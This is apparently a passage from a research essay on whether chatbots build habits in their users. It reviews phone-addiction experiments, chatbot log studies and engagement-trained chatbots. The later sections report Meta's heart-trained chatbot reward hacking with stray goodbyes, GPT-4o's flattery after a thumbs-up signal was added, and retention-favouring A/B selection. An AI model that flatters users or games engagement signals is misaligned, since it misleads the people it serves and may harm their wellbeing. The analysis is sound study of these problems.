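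Turner and colleagues found no link between wellbeing and habit weight, action learning rate or reward learning rate. In the discovery sample, wellbeing seemed to have a curved relationship with habit weight and action learning rate, but this disappeared in the confirmatory sample. The happiness questionnaire mainly captures positive feelings. The researchers also say they can't tell whether there is no relationship or the study was too small to detect one. The result does not support the idea that people who respond more to likes, or who post more out of habit, are less happy.

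### What a chatbot version would need

No published study seems to have fitted a model of this kind to chatbot usage logs. The closest work is an experiment by Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025), *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, in which 334 people discussed assigned topics, such as gratitude or depression, with a chatbot for about five minutes each. The researchers used the emotional tone of each participant's own messages as a stand-in for reward and calculated prediction errors from it. People whose messages were more positive than expected tended to report being happier afterwards. However, the model predicts happiness, not whether people would come back for another conversation, which reinforcement requires.

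Two log studies follow chatbot users over time, but neither treats replies as rewards. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, examined about 140,000 conversations by 7,955 people and found that the way they phrased requests settled within three to five conversations. Someone who wrote "please" in one of their first five conversations was 11.5 times as likely to use it in a later one as someone who hadn't. This resembles a habit, but a person who says "please" to everybody would show the same pattern. Zhu and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by giving each user a separate baseline in their statistical model, but this can't fully solve the problem because early use of a word is also a fixed fact about each user. They also state that their data can't support causal claims.

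Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for six months in 2024. Across the service, the number of messages per conversation rose about 1.5 times because new users behaved differently from the start. Individual users changed very little, and moderately active users sent fewer messages per conversation over time. Because a change in who uses a chatbot could be mistaken for the chatbot drawing people in, any search for reinforcement has to follow the same people over time, as the Twitter study did.

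A chatbot study would also have to decide what counts as a reward. Likes are easy to count, but a chatbot's reply might reward its user by solving a problem, offering praise or being available at midnight. Researchers could estimate how much each of these matters instead of assuming it. Das and Lavoie (2014), in *Home Is Where the Up-Votes Are*, did something similar with 1,696 users of Reddit, where people post in topic communities and receive both votes and written replies. They inferred the relative value of votes and replies from the communities in which people chose to post next, then tested the model's predictions on choices they had not used to fit it. This test is essential because a study that defines reward as whatever brings users back will always find that rewards do so.

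The method also works only if rewards vary. If a chatbot praises nearly everything, its user soon expects praise, just as the woman on Twitter came to expect twelve likes. The prediction error shrinks towards zero, leaving no surprises whose effects an analyst could measure. Even if the user would start using the chatbot less as soon as the praise stopped, the logs might contain no sign of reinforcement, and detecting it would require withholding the praise.

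Several user behaviors could serve as the response. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a paper on training chatbots, lists thumbs up or down, continuing the conversation, the tone of the user's next message and returning the next day. Each can be misleading. People often continue a conversation to correct a wrong reply ("no, I meant column C") and leave once they have the right one. The time until the next visit is the nearest equivalent to the gap between posts, but the best replies could be followed by the longest gaps, because someone whose spreadsheet now works may have no reason to return for weeks. This measure makes more sense for companion chatbots, where one good conversation is less likely to remove the reason for the next.

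Changing needs are a more serious problem with companions, however. After her sister moves away, the woman with the companion chatbot writes sadder and more personal messages. The chatbot answers with more sympathy than usual, and she returns sooner because she is lonely. An analyst would see unusually warm replies followed by shorter gaps, the same pattern that Turner and colleagues used to identify reward learning.

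This problem is worse for chatbots than for Twitter because a chatbot replies to what the user has just written. In Heffner and colleagues' experiment, which scored tone from 0 to 10, the chatbot's messages were about 0.6 points more positive for each point more positive a participant's messages were. The warmth of a reply therefore partly reflects the user's own mood. An analyst would need to work out how the chatbot chooses its replies before treating them as rewards that the user did not influence.

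Differences in reply quality cause a similar problem, because warmer replies may also be more useful, and usefulness is hard to measure from logs. Hicke and Tomlinson had two people judge whether the chatbot had completed the user's task, and the judges agreed on only 62 per cent of conversations. Software that labelled the same conversations matched one judge on 52 per cent and the other on 39 per cent. Perceived quality can also rise with use. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants found the chatbot more useful and felt closer to it from one session to the next, whichever version they used.

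Simulation could at least show how serious these problems are. Researchers could add a model in which users' needs rise and fall, the chatbot responds more warmly to greater need, and its replies don't affect later use. If this model also produced shorter gaps after unusually warm replies, that pattern alone would not be evidence of reinforcement in chatbot logs.

A better solution is to find changes in the replies that are unrelated to the user's needs, such as model updates. Zhu and colleagues found that 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 began to vary their phrasing again, but these people had chosen to switch, perhaps because they had a new kind of task. An update that reaches everyone on the same day would be more informative. The best option is an experiment in which a company could vary only the praise, at random between users, and compare how soon they return. Payments can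 also help separate habit from need, as researchers have shown with phone use.

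## The digital addiction experiment and its use for chatbots

An experiment can separate habit from need by randomly varying people's past use without changing their present circumstances. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) did this with phones. In spring 2020, the economists recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that didn't mention phone use. Participants installed an app that recorded their screen time for about three months. At the start, they spent an average of 153 minutes a day on the apps the study covered, which were Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

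The researchers offered a random quarter of participants money to use these apps less. Separately, they gave a random 60 per cent a tool for limiting their own future use, so some people had both and some had neither.

### Payments and habit

The experiment paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut their use below a benchmark based on their own recent average. The payments lasted three weeks, and participants knew about them three weeks in advance. During those three weeks, the paid group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the unpaid group, a drop of 39 per cent. The difference was 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day in the three weeks after that.

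Once the payments stopped, both groups had the same apps on the same terms. Random assignment also gave them much the same mix of boredom, loneliness and free time. The main remaining difference was how much they had used the apps recently. If use depended only on present needs, the gap in use should have closed on the first unpaid day. It closed slowly, which is evidence of habit formation.

This kind of habit needn't be automatic. Allcott and colleagues point out that people may have forgotten how to get the most out of an app, or lost touch with friends on it. The payments also rewarded staying off the apps, so part of the lingering reduction could be newly learned abstinence undergoing extinction rather than a weakened old habit. Either way, the experiment doesn't show which feature of the apps had reinforced their use.

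### Limits and self-control

The limit tool let people set a daily maximum for each app. Changes took effect only the next day, so nobody could raise a limit while scrolling. Depending on the version, people who reached a limit could get more time immediately, after a wait of up to 20 minutes, or not at all.

About 89 per cent of the group set limits that would have restricted their earlier use, and 78 per cent still had such limits in the last three weeks. Access to the tool reduced use by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks.

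Economists call such a tool a commitment device. Someone who expects to choose well tomorrow has no reason to want one, since it can only take options away. A person who sets a limit expects to want more tomorrow than she now thinks she should have, which is a self-control problem. Participants also gave up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. A habit by itself doesn't imply this conflict, since a pianist may practise more this month because she practised last month and be happy about it.

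Participants kept their limits for weeks after the last survey, so a wish to please the researchers probably doesn't explain the whole effect. It may have contributed, because the surveys asked participants for their ideal limits and encouraged them to adopt these. Allcott and colleagues expect that the tool would have had a smaller effect without the guided set-up. About 12 of the 22 minutes moved to other apps on the same phone, so people regained only some of the time.

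### A model of habit and temptation

The economists' model treats habit as a stock of past use, which grows with use and decays over time. In its simpler version, two equations describe each three-week period:

next stock = ρ × (present stock + present use)

present use = (ξ + ζ × present stock + γ − price) / k

Here ρ is the share that carries over to the next period, and ζ is how much the stock raises the value of using the app now. ξ is the app's appeal apart from habit. Temptation, γ, is extra appeal that people feel when they pick up the phone but leave out when they plan ahead. k is how quickly an extra hour loses value as daily use rises.

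Suppose a woman starts with no habit. She would use the app for 60 minutes a day because of its appeal alone, and temptation adds 24 minutes. Each minute of use in one period adds a third of a minute in the next, which is close to the economists' estimate of 0.34.

| | First period (minutes a day) | Habit carried over | Second period (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With temptation | 60 + 24 = 84 | 84/3 = 28 | 60 + 24 + 28 = 112 |
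| Without temptation | 60 | 60/3 = 20 | 60 + 20 = 80 |
| With temptation, and a payment in the first period | 84 − 54 = 30 | 30/3 = 10 | 60 + 24 + 10 = 94 |

Temptation adds 24 minutes to her use in the first period and 32 in the second, although she is no more easily tempted than before. The extra 8 minutes come from the habit that her earlier lapses built. After the payment ends, she still uses the app 18 minutes a day less because of it.

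People may also misjudge their temptation. If this woman expects it to add only 18 minutes, she will forecast 84 − 6 = 78 minutes for the first period and then exceed her forecast. Participants with neither treatment underestimated their use by about 6 minutes a day, even though the surveys reminded them of their recent use and rewarded accurate forecasts. The economists calculate from this error that people underestimated temptation by about a quarter.

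Participants predicted quite accurately that the payments would have a lasting effect, but they hardly acted on this. Someone who knows that payments start in three weeks should cut down early, because a weaker habit makes the money easier to earn. The model predicts that people who fully account for habit would cut their use by 16 minutes a day before the payments start. In the second half of the waiting period, participants cut their use by only about 2 minutes a day, which was not statistically significant.

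### How the estimate reaches 31 per cent

The payment shows how strongly use responds to price. A charge of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes, so k is 2.50/(56/60), or about 2.68. In the first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes. If the limits eliminated temptation entirely, temptation is worth 2.68 × 24.3/60, or about $1.09 an hour. A tax of that size would reduce use to the amount people would choose in advance.

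The fading of the payment's effect, from 56 minutes to 19 and then 12, shows how long the habit lasts. It gives a ρ of about 0.30 and implies that each minute in the stock adds 1.15 minutes of use. For someone whose use is steady, the stock settles at ρ/(1 − ρ), or about 0.43, of daily use. Every minute of lasting use therefore brings another 1.15 × 0.43, or about 0.49, through habit. The long-run effect of temptation is

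24.3/(1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

which is 31 per cent of the original 153 minutes.

Only half of the 48 minutes comes from an observed reduction. The rest depends on habit amplifying the effect of limits, as the payment data suggest. If it does, the effect should have grown during the experiment as people with limits lost their old habits. Running the estimated equations forward gives a reduction of about 41 minutes by the fourth three-week period, but the reduction in the last week of the experiment was 19 minutes.

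Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but don't make that calculation. They suggest that habits may respond differently to payments and to limits, or that people may have become less motivated to use the limits. Either could be true, but the 16 per cent that the limits actually removed is a safer figure than 31 per cent.

Other assumptions could raise the estimate. If the limits removed only some of the temptation, the true effect would be larger, and most of the economists' alternative methods gave higher values for temptation, up to about $3 an hour. The model also assumes that demand follows a straight line and that habits decay by the same proportion each period. The participants, who had answered a Facebook advertisement early in the pandemic, were younger and more educated than the average American adult, but reweighting them to resemble the population raised the estimate.

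The effect varies widely around the average. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief based on the experiment, that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

### What people would charge to give up chatbots

Economists studying chatbots have so far mainly measured how much people say the tools are worth to them. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed American users of generative AI in July 2025 and March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all such tools for a month in exchange for one randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The choice was hypothetical, so nobody gave up the tools or received the money. The smallest sum a person would take is called their willingness to accept.

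Since each person saw only one offer, the researchers fitted a curve to the share who refused at each price. The average value is the area under that curve, up to $500. It rose from $98 in 2025 to $124.50 in 2026. The estimated median, the price at which half of users would give up AI for a month, rose from $3.40 to $11.40, although the paper also gives the 2025 figure as $2.27. The averages are much higher than the medians because some people value the tools highly, and 12 per cent in 2026 refused even $500.

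The rise in price doesn't show whether chatbots became more useful or people became more dependent on them. In the model of phone use, the value of access rises if the app has more to offer (ξ) or if the user has a larger stock of past use. Both probably changed between the surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the increase unsurprising because the models improved, but many users had also been using chatbots for eight more months. The surveys also questioned different people, and the number of American users grew from about 98 million to 115 million, so a change in who uses AI could have affected the price too.

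Temptation complicates things further because it can lower the price a user would accept to give up a chatbot. Suppose the woman who writes to her companion chatbot every night wishes she could stop. An offer to pay her to lose access from tomorrow morning would then serve as a commitment device, and she might accept $1 or even pay to be cut off. The lowest offer was $1, so the survey couldn't distinguish her from someone who barely uses the chatbot. A person with a strong habit and no wish to break it might refuse $500, as might a programmer who earns her living with the tool.

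Frequent use was the strongest predictor of a high price, but usefulness and habit could explain this equally well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say their study isn't a full account of welfare and name "digital addiction" among the things it leaves out. A better test would pay a random group to abstain for several weeks, restore their access, and ask for their price again. If their price fell relative to that of people who never stopped, either past use had kept it high or the break had taught them how well they could manage without access.

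### Taking the help away

Removing a tool can also show what its users do without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three short online experiments, with 1,222 people, that used this method. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had the chatbot GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it the solutions, so participants could get an answer just by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and both groups faced the same last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on getting answers right.

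The second experiment added a test before the help began and gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples, which also disappeared. The third used reading comprehension questions.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI: AI group / control group | Skipped without AI: AI group / control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with an earlier test | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
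| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in their first experiment. They excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could have the chatbot solve them. Along with a few failed attention checks, this rule removed 43 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group. The control group had therefore lost most of its weakest members before the comparison began.

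The second experiment based exclusions on the earlier test instead. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.24). People who said they had mainly asked for answers did skip more than the control group (13 per cent compared with 7 per cent), but they had chosen to use the chatbot that way. They had skipped no more than others in the earlier test, though its three problems were easy and may not have revealed who would give up on hard ones.

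The results are stronger evidence that the AI group performed worse than that it became less persistent. By the final problems, the control group had been doing fractions unaided for ten minutes, while much of the AI group had been typing requests. Lack of practice could explain why the AI group solved fewer problems, and finding the problems harder could explain why it skipped more. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of motivation independent of ability, which seems too strong. A longer final test would show whether the AI group caught up after a few problems.

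*Skinner's AI*, a critical blog post by flyingpenguin, describes the experiment as conditioning followed by extinction. It argues that ten minutes of perfectly reliable answers taught people to expect them, and that the drop measures their reaction to suddenly losing those answers rather than any damage to their ability. The warning about ability is fair, because Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the chatbot and don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

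The comparison with extinction is less convincing. Participants had been rewarded for asking the chatbot for answers, which they could no longer do once the sidebar was gone. The experiment recorded a different behaviour, attempting fractions, so it can't show that the answers had reinforced use of the chatbot. To test this, researchers could bring the sidebar back at a small price per question and see whether people who had used it before bought more answers than equally skilled people who hadn't.

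Losing access to AI doesn't always hurt performance either. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 210 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about a topic such as gene editing and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher than the others on a test taken without it, and 0.27 higher about a week later. The students could win money for correct answers, and most of those who used AI wanted explanations rather than finished text. The AI group also broke the rules more often during the first test, which could have inflated its score that day. Together with the fraction experiments, these results suggest that the effect of losing a chatbot depends heavily on what people used it for.

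### The chatbot experiment still to run

No published study seems to have repeated both halves of the phone experiment with chatbots. The closest is Zhao, Wang and colleagues' *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), a study of 625 ChatGPT users. The researchers paid a random half to avoid AI assistants for 14 days and the rest to avoid them for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services and checked for messages sent from each participant's ChatGPT account on other devices.

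Two weeks after the ban ended, people in the 14-day group said they were spending less time on AI than the one-day group did, by 0.43 standard deviations. But among the 326 people who shared their logs, the two groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or minutes (p = 0.69 or higher). People who have spent two weeks avoiding AI for a study may well feel they ought to report using less of it, so the logs deserve more weight. However, the logs cover only half the participants, and a modest change in habit could have gone undetected.

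The design also made habit hard to detect. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to stop for $40 a week, which excludes those who would find it hardest. About 84 per cent of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and anyone who postponed work during the two weeks may have used it more afterwards to catch up, which would mask a weakened habit. Abstaining might also change what people need. The 14-day group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, and some of its members described turning to friends or colleagues with questions they would otherwise have asked AI. If they had kept doing so, they might have used ChatGPT less simply because they had other help.

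Zhao and colleagues didn't offer participants a tool to limit their use, so their experiment can't measure self-control problems. Other evidence suggests that some users have them. In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), computing students told interviewers that they didn't want to use AI but felt unable to stop. In *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI* (2026), programming students wrote their own rules for using it. Of 185 students, 23 said they forgot the rules between check-ins and 21 abandoned them under pressure, such as a looming deadline. But the rules couldn't block AI use, and the students wrote them as part of a course, so the study provides little evidence about how many would choose a binding limit.

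A full copy of the phone experiment would start by recording three weeks of ordinary chatbot use across all of a person's devices. The researchers would then announce the payments, wait three weeks, and pay a random group for three weeks to use chatbots less, without requiring them to stop. They would follow everyone for at least six weeks afterwards. In a separate random draw, they would give some people a tool for setting daily limits that took effect the next day. Everyone would forecast their own use, and people with the tool would say how much money they would give up to keep it.

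Researchers would have to change some details to use this experiment for chatbots. Minutes of use are a poor measure because a chatbot may answer in seconds or work alone for an hour, so they should also count conversations and days of use. They should analyse companionship separately from work, and ask whether people had postponed tasks or found help elsewhere. If they recruited new users, they would also need a comparison activity, because people may keep up any pastime introduced in a study. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 62 per cent of one group kept playing word games afterwards, while 22 per cent of another kept using the companion.

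Even this experiment would not show what had built the habit. To test whether praise had done so, the researchers could give a random half of users a chatbot that praised them often and the other half one that answered equally well but with little praise. After six weeks, everyone would get the version with little praise. If praise had built a habit, the people who had received it often should keep using the chatbot more than the others, even though both groups now had the same version. Losing the praise might disappoint them at first, so the comparison would have to run for several weeks.

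The researchers could also offer a commitment device that turned off only the chatbot's praise, starting the next day. In their policy brief, Allcott and colleagues distinguish features that people enjoy and would choose again from features they use in the moment but would rather not have if choosing in advance. If many users lingered over compliments at night and switched them off the next morning, praise would be the second, addictive kind of feature for them.

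## Chatbots trained on users' reactions

Companies that run chatbots already conduct A/B tests, in which they give random groups of users different versions and compare what the users do, usually to find out which version people like or use more. Chai, Meta and OpenAI have all described using signals from users to adjust their chatbots' replies, then testing the adjusted chatbots this way. These tests come close to experiments that could reveal reinforcement of users' behavior, but the companies designed them to choose between models, not to find out whether users were learning anything.

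### Chai and the best of four replies

Chai runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) tried to make the app's users talk for longer and come back more often. The researchers took labels from what users already did on the app instead of paying people to judge replies.

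One label marked a reply as engaging if the user went on to send at least a set number of messages, such as two. With that threshold, the first eight replies in a ten-reply conversation would count as engaging and the last two would not. Another label marked a reply as bad if the user pressed a button to ask for a different one. The researchers also used star ratings, which the app requested for 5 per cent of replies.

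These labels are crude. If a user stops typing because her train has arrived, the last two replies count as dull. Such errors mostly average out over millions of conversations, but a friendly "good night" from the chatbot would count as dull nearly every time, because it tends to come last.

The researchers used millions of labelled replies to train a reward model, which estimated how likely a reply was to be engaging given the conversation so far. For each user message, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the user saw only the one the reward model scored highest. The researchers did not use the reward model to retrain the chatbot.

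The researchers tested the system by randomly giving some users the chatbot with the reward model and others the same chatbot without it. A reward model trained on 12 million continuation labels lengthened the average conversation by 51 per cent. Drafting 16 replies instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 14 per cent. Together, the two gains would come to about 71 per cent, which may explain the gain of up to 70 per cent that the paper's abstract gives without showing its source.

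A separate 30-day test measured return visits among new users, with at least 10,000 in each group. It compared three reward models with the plain chatbot.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

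These are relative changes. If 10 per cent of people with the plain chatbot were still active on day 30, a 30 per cent increase would raise that share to 13 per cent. The paper doesn't give the actual share.

The table suggests that longer conversations did not lead to better retention, although the abstract says they did. Predicting whether people would keep talking lengthened conversations most but improved retention least. Predicting whether they would reject the reply hardly changed the length of conversations but produced twice the gain in retention. Replies that people don't reject are probably better replies, so much of the extra retention may have come from people returning to a chatbot that worked better.

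The star ratings support this. Users gave four stars, the maximum, to 84 per cent of the replies they rated. Selecting replies likely to get at least three stars lengthened conversations by about 10 per cent, but selecting those likely to get four had no clear effect on length. Avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than finding ones that people loved. An artificial one-second delay also shortened conversations by 3 per cent.

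The averages leave out the heaviest use. On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's conversations had ten or fewer messages, but 1.2 per cent, or more than 6,000, had over 500. Irvine and colleagues included only conversations of up to 100 messages, because a few very long ones would make the average unstable. This is statistically sensible, but it removes the conversations most relevant to compulsive use.

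The paper also doesn't describe how the selected replies differed from the rejected ones. They may have been funnier, more flattering or more likely to end in a question.

### Meta and the goodbyes

Meta trained its chatbot on heart reactions, which users give deliberately. People using Meta AI can hold a finger on a reply to add a heart, which the company calls a "love" reaction, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* explains that Meta's researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week. This is only a correlation, since someone who likes the chatbot immediately will probably both give hearts and return.

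The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of which had hearts, to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Unlike Chai, they then used the scores to train the chatbot. For each practice prompt, the chatbot produced four replies, and training made it more likely to write replies like the highest-scoring one. Two other reward models scored helpfulness and safety on separate sets of prompts. The researchers compared three versions, which all gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, but gave hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The live test covered at least a million prompts for each version.

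| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Replies containing "bye" | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | 2.8% | 1.28 |

At the highest weight, hearts rose by 28 per cent, or 280 per million replies. The replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The helpfulness score, which comes from a reward model and not from users, fell by 16 per cent.

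The 9.7 per cent gain at the lower weight is less certain than it looks. Meta assigned users to versions but calculated the uncertainty as if every prompt were independent. A few people who give hearts to everything could sway the result, and its p-value of 0.034 was already close to the usual 0.05 cutoff. The 28 per cent gain is large enough that this probably doesn't matter.

The chatbot also began to end conversations for no reason. It answered one user's greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat. When another user typed gibberish, the most strongly optimised version said goodbye repeatedly.

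This happened because people tend to give hearts as they leave, often to the chatbot's goodbye. In Meta's data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart. The reward model learned this correlation, and training then made the chatbot say goodbye more often, whether or not the user was leaving. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. Stray goodbyes are fairly harmless, but similar training with simulated users has produced manipulative behavior.

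Under Chai's continuation label, the same goodbyes would have counted as failures. So training on users' reactions doesn't necessarily produce a chatbot that prolongs conversations, because the result depends on when and why people give the reaction. The two versions Meta trained on heart reactions ended their replies with a question about half as often as the original. Whether people left sooner is unknown, because Meta didn't publish conversation lengths or return visits from the live test.

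### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o affected far more people, because GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The company released it on 24 and 25 April, and complaints about its flattery began right away. When one user asked, as a joke, about opening a cafe for soggy cereal, ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the episode in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

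OpenAI first explained in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It gave a longer account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During training, several reward signals score each reply on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like it, and the weights on these signals determine which replies become more common. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

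An invented example shows how a modest change in weights could do this. Suppose the main signal scores a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, and the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. With 70 per cent of the weight on the main signal, the frank reply scores 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71 and the flattering one scores 0.69. With 60 per cent, the scores are 0.68 and 0.72, so training starts to favour flattery.

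It is uncertain how much the thumbs signal contributed. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they may have increased sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries say more definitely that the company had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. Retraining the model without the thumbs signal would help show how much it contributed, but OpenAI doesn't mention such a test in either of its accounts.

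Before the launch, expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to validate users and keep conversations going. But the launch process included no test for sycophancy, the other tests looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the new version. According to four employees, those users were also more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI launched it and later said that this was the wrong decision.

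On the Sunday after the launch, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On the Monday, it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. That version was also a flawed baseline, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic.

The favourable test and the hostile reception may both have reflected what users thought, since most may have enjoyed the flattery while a vocal minority hated it. Also, people who give a thumbs up or down, or choose between two replies, judge individual replies, so their ratings can miss how tiresome compliments become with repetition.

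Users' reactions influenced the model through the A/B test as well as the thumbs signal. The company launched whichever of its engineers' many candidate versions users preferred, much as Chai's system drafted four replies and showed the one with the best score. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post, argues that choosing models this way can favour retention over helpfulness, partly because retention is easier to measure. This can happen even if no one puts retention into the training objective.

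OpenAI's spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". They often do show this, but the version that OpenAI withdrew for flattery had also done well on return visits, so an increase isn't enough to show that a chatbot has become more useful. This also casts doubt on the company's first remedy, which was to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Return visits are a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, and the flattering version still did well on them.

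### What the live tests show about users

An A/B test assigns versions at random, so an event such as a sister's move is about equally likely in every group, and changing needs are a poor explanation for a difference between large groups. Chai's retention result shows that something about the selected replies made more people come back, and in this respect it is stronger evidence than any pattern in usage logs.

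Those replies were probably better reinforcers than the ones they replaced, in the broad sense in which a dictionary reinforces its own use. The narrower claims remain untested. Nobody can say whether praise or warmth added anything to the replies' quality without knowing how the replies differed. The test also can't show habit formation, because people who got the selected replies kept getting them for all 30 days. They may have returned on day 30 only because they expected to enjoy that day's conversation.

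Chai's advantage in retention grew with the logarithm of the number of days, so it grew about as much from day 1 to day 5 as from day 5 to day 25. This is weak evidence that people decided early whether they enjoyed the app, rather than forming a habit that strengthened over weeks, though some habits might form within days.

Chai could have tested for a habit by extending the experiment. Suppose each group starts with 10,000 people, and on day 30, 1,300 of those with the reward model are active, compared with 1,000 of those without it. The company then switches off the reward model. As with the phone payments, a gap between the groups that lasted well after people had noticed the change would suggest a habit. The comparison would have to include all 10,000 people in each group, because those still active on day 30 are no longer a random selection. The better replies have kept some people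 who would otherwise have left.

Meta's 28 per cent increase in hearts is even weaker evidence of learning by users. A heart is a reaction to the reply someone has just read, so the increase may mean only that people saw more replies they liked. The users supplied the reward, and the model's behaviour changed in response. To show that the model also shaped its users, Meta would have to find that people given the warmer version later wrote differently or came back more often than other users.

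OpenAI's A/B test compared versions that differed in much more than flattery. The employees' accounts don't include how much return visits increased or how long the test ran. The rollback took the new version away from everyone at once, which could have served as a crude extinction test, but people had used that version for only about four days and its replacement was also sycophantic.

OpenAI permanently retired GPT-4o in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users still used the model every day and that some were protesting, partly because they found its successor cold. These users had chosen to stay with an old model over newer ones, so they were probably unusually attached to it. Their protests don't show whether its replies had created that attachment or had suited people who already wanted this kind of company.

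### Measuring emotional reliance

OpenAI has since introduced tests for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it. In October 2025, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* described a test in which an automated grader checks whether the chatbot's replies break the company's policies on emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* announced that the company would add emotional reliance to its standard safety testing for future models.

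OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a version of the test for users under 18, on which the new model scored better than its predecessor. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for this test and warns that the scores don't estimate how often problems occur in ordinary use.

More importantly, these tests grade the chatbot's replies and do not track changes in users. The woman who writes to her companion every night could become more dependent on it even if every reply passes. A model could also fail the tests without changing anyone's behaviour.

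Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's safety team also analysed a sample of real users' conversations after the company released GPT-5 in August 2025. The team found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15 per cent of users, which would be about 1.2 million of the 800 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. But a single estimate can't show whether attachment grows with use or whether the chatbot causes it.

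OpenAI has said publicly that it doesn't train its chatbot to hold people's attention. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting* quotes the company as saying, "We're not trying to maximize the time you spend with ChatGPT". In October 2025, however, an internal memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. That goal is compatible with the statement, since more people could visit for fewer minutes each, but a target for daily users gives a company a reason to launch whichever version brings people back.

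OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a post about the company's published rules for its models, is more carefully worded. It describes a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Applying this rule requires distinguishing time that benefits users from time that doesn't, which session lengths and return visits can't do. The post acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the rules. It also says the rules leave out details of training, so they don't show how much weight training now gives to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

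Replies that encourage people to continue the conversation are still an issue. In March 2026, OpenAI updated one of its models to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", according to TechRadar's *Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity* (2026). Rewarding a model for continued conversation could produce such phrasing, but the model could also learn it from the many web pages written that way.

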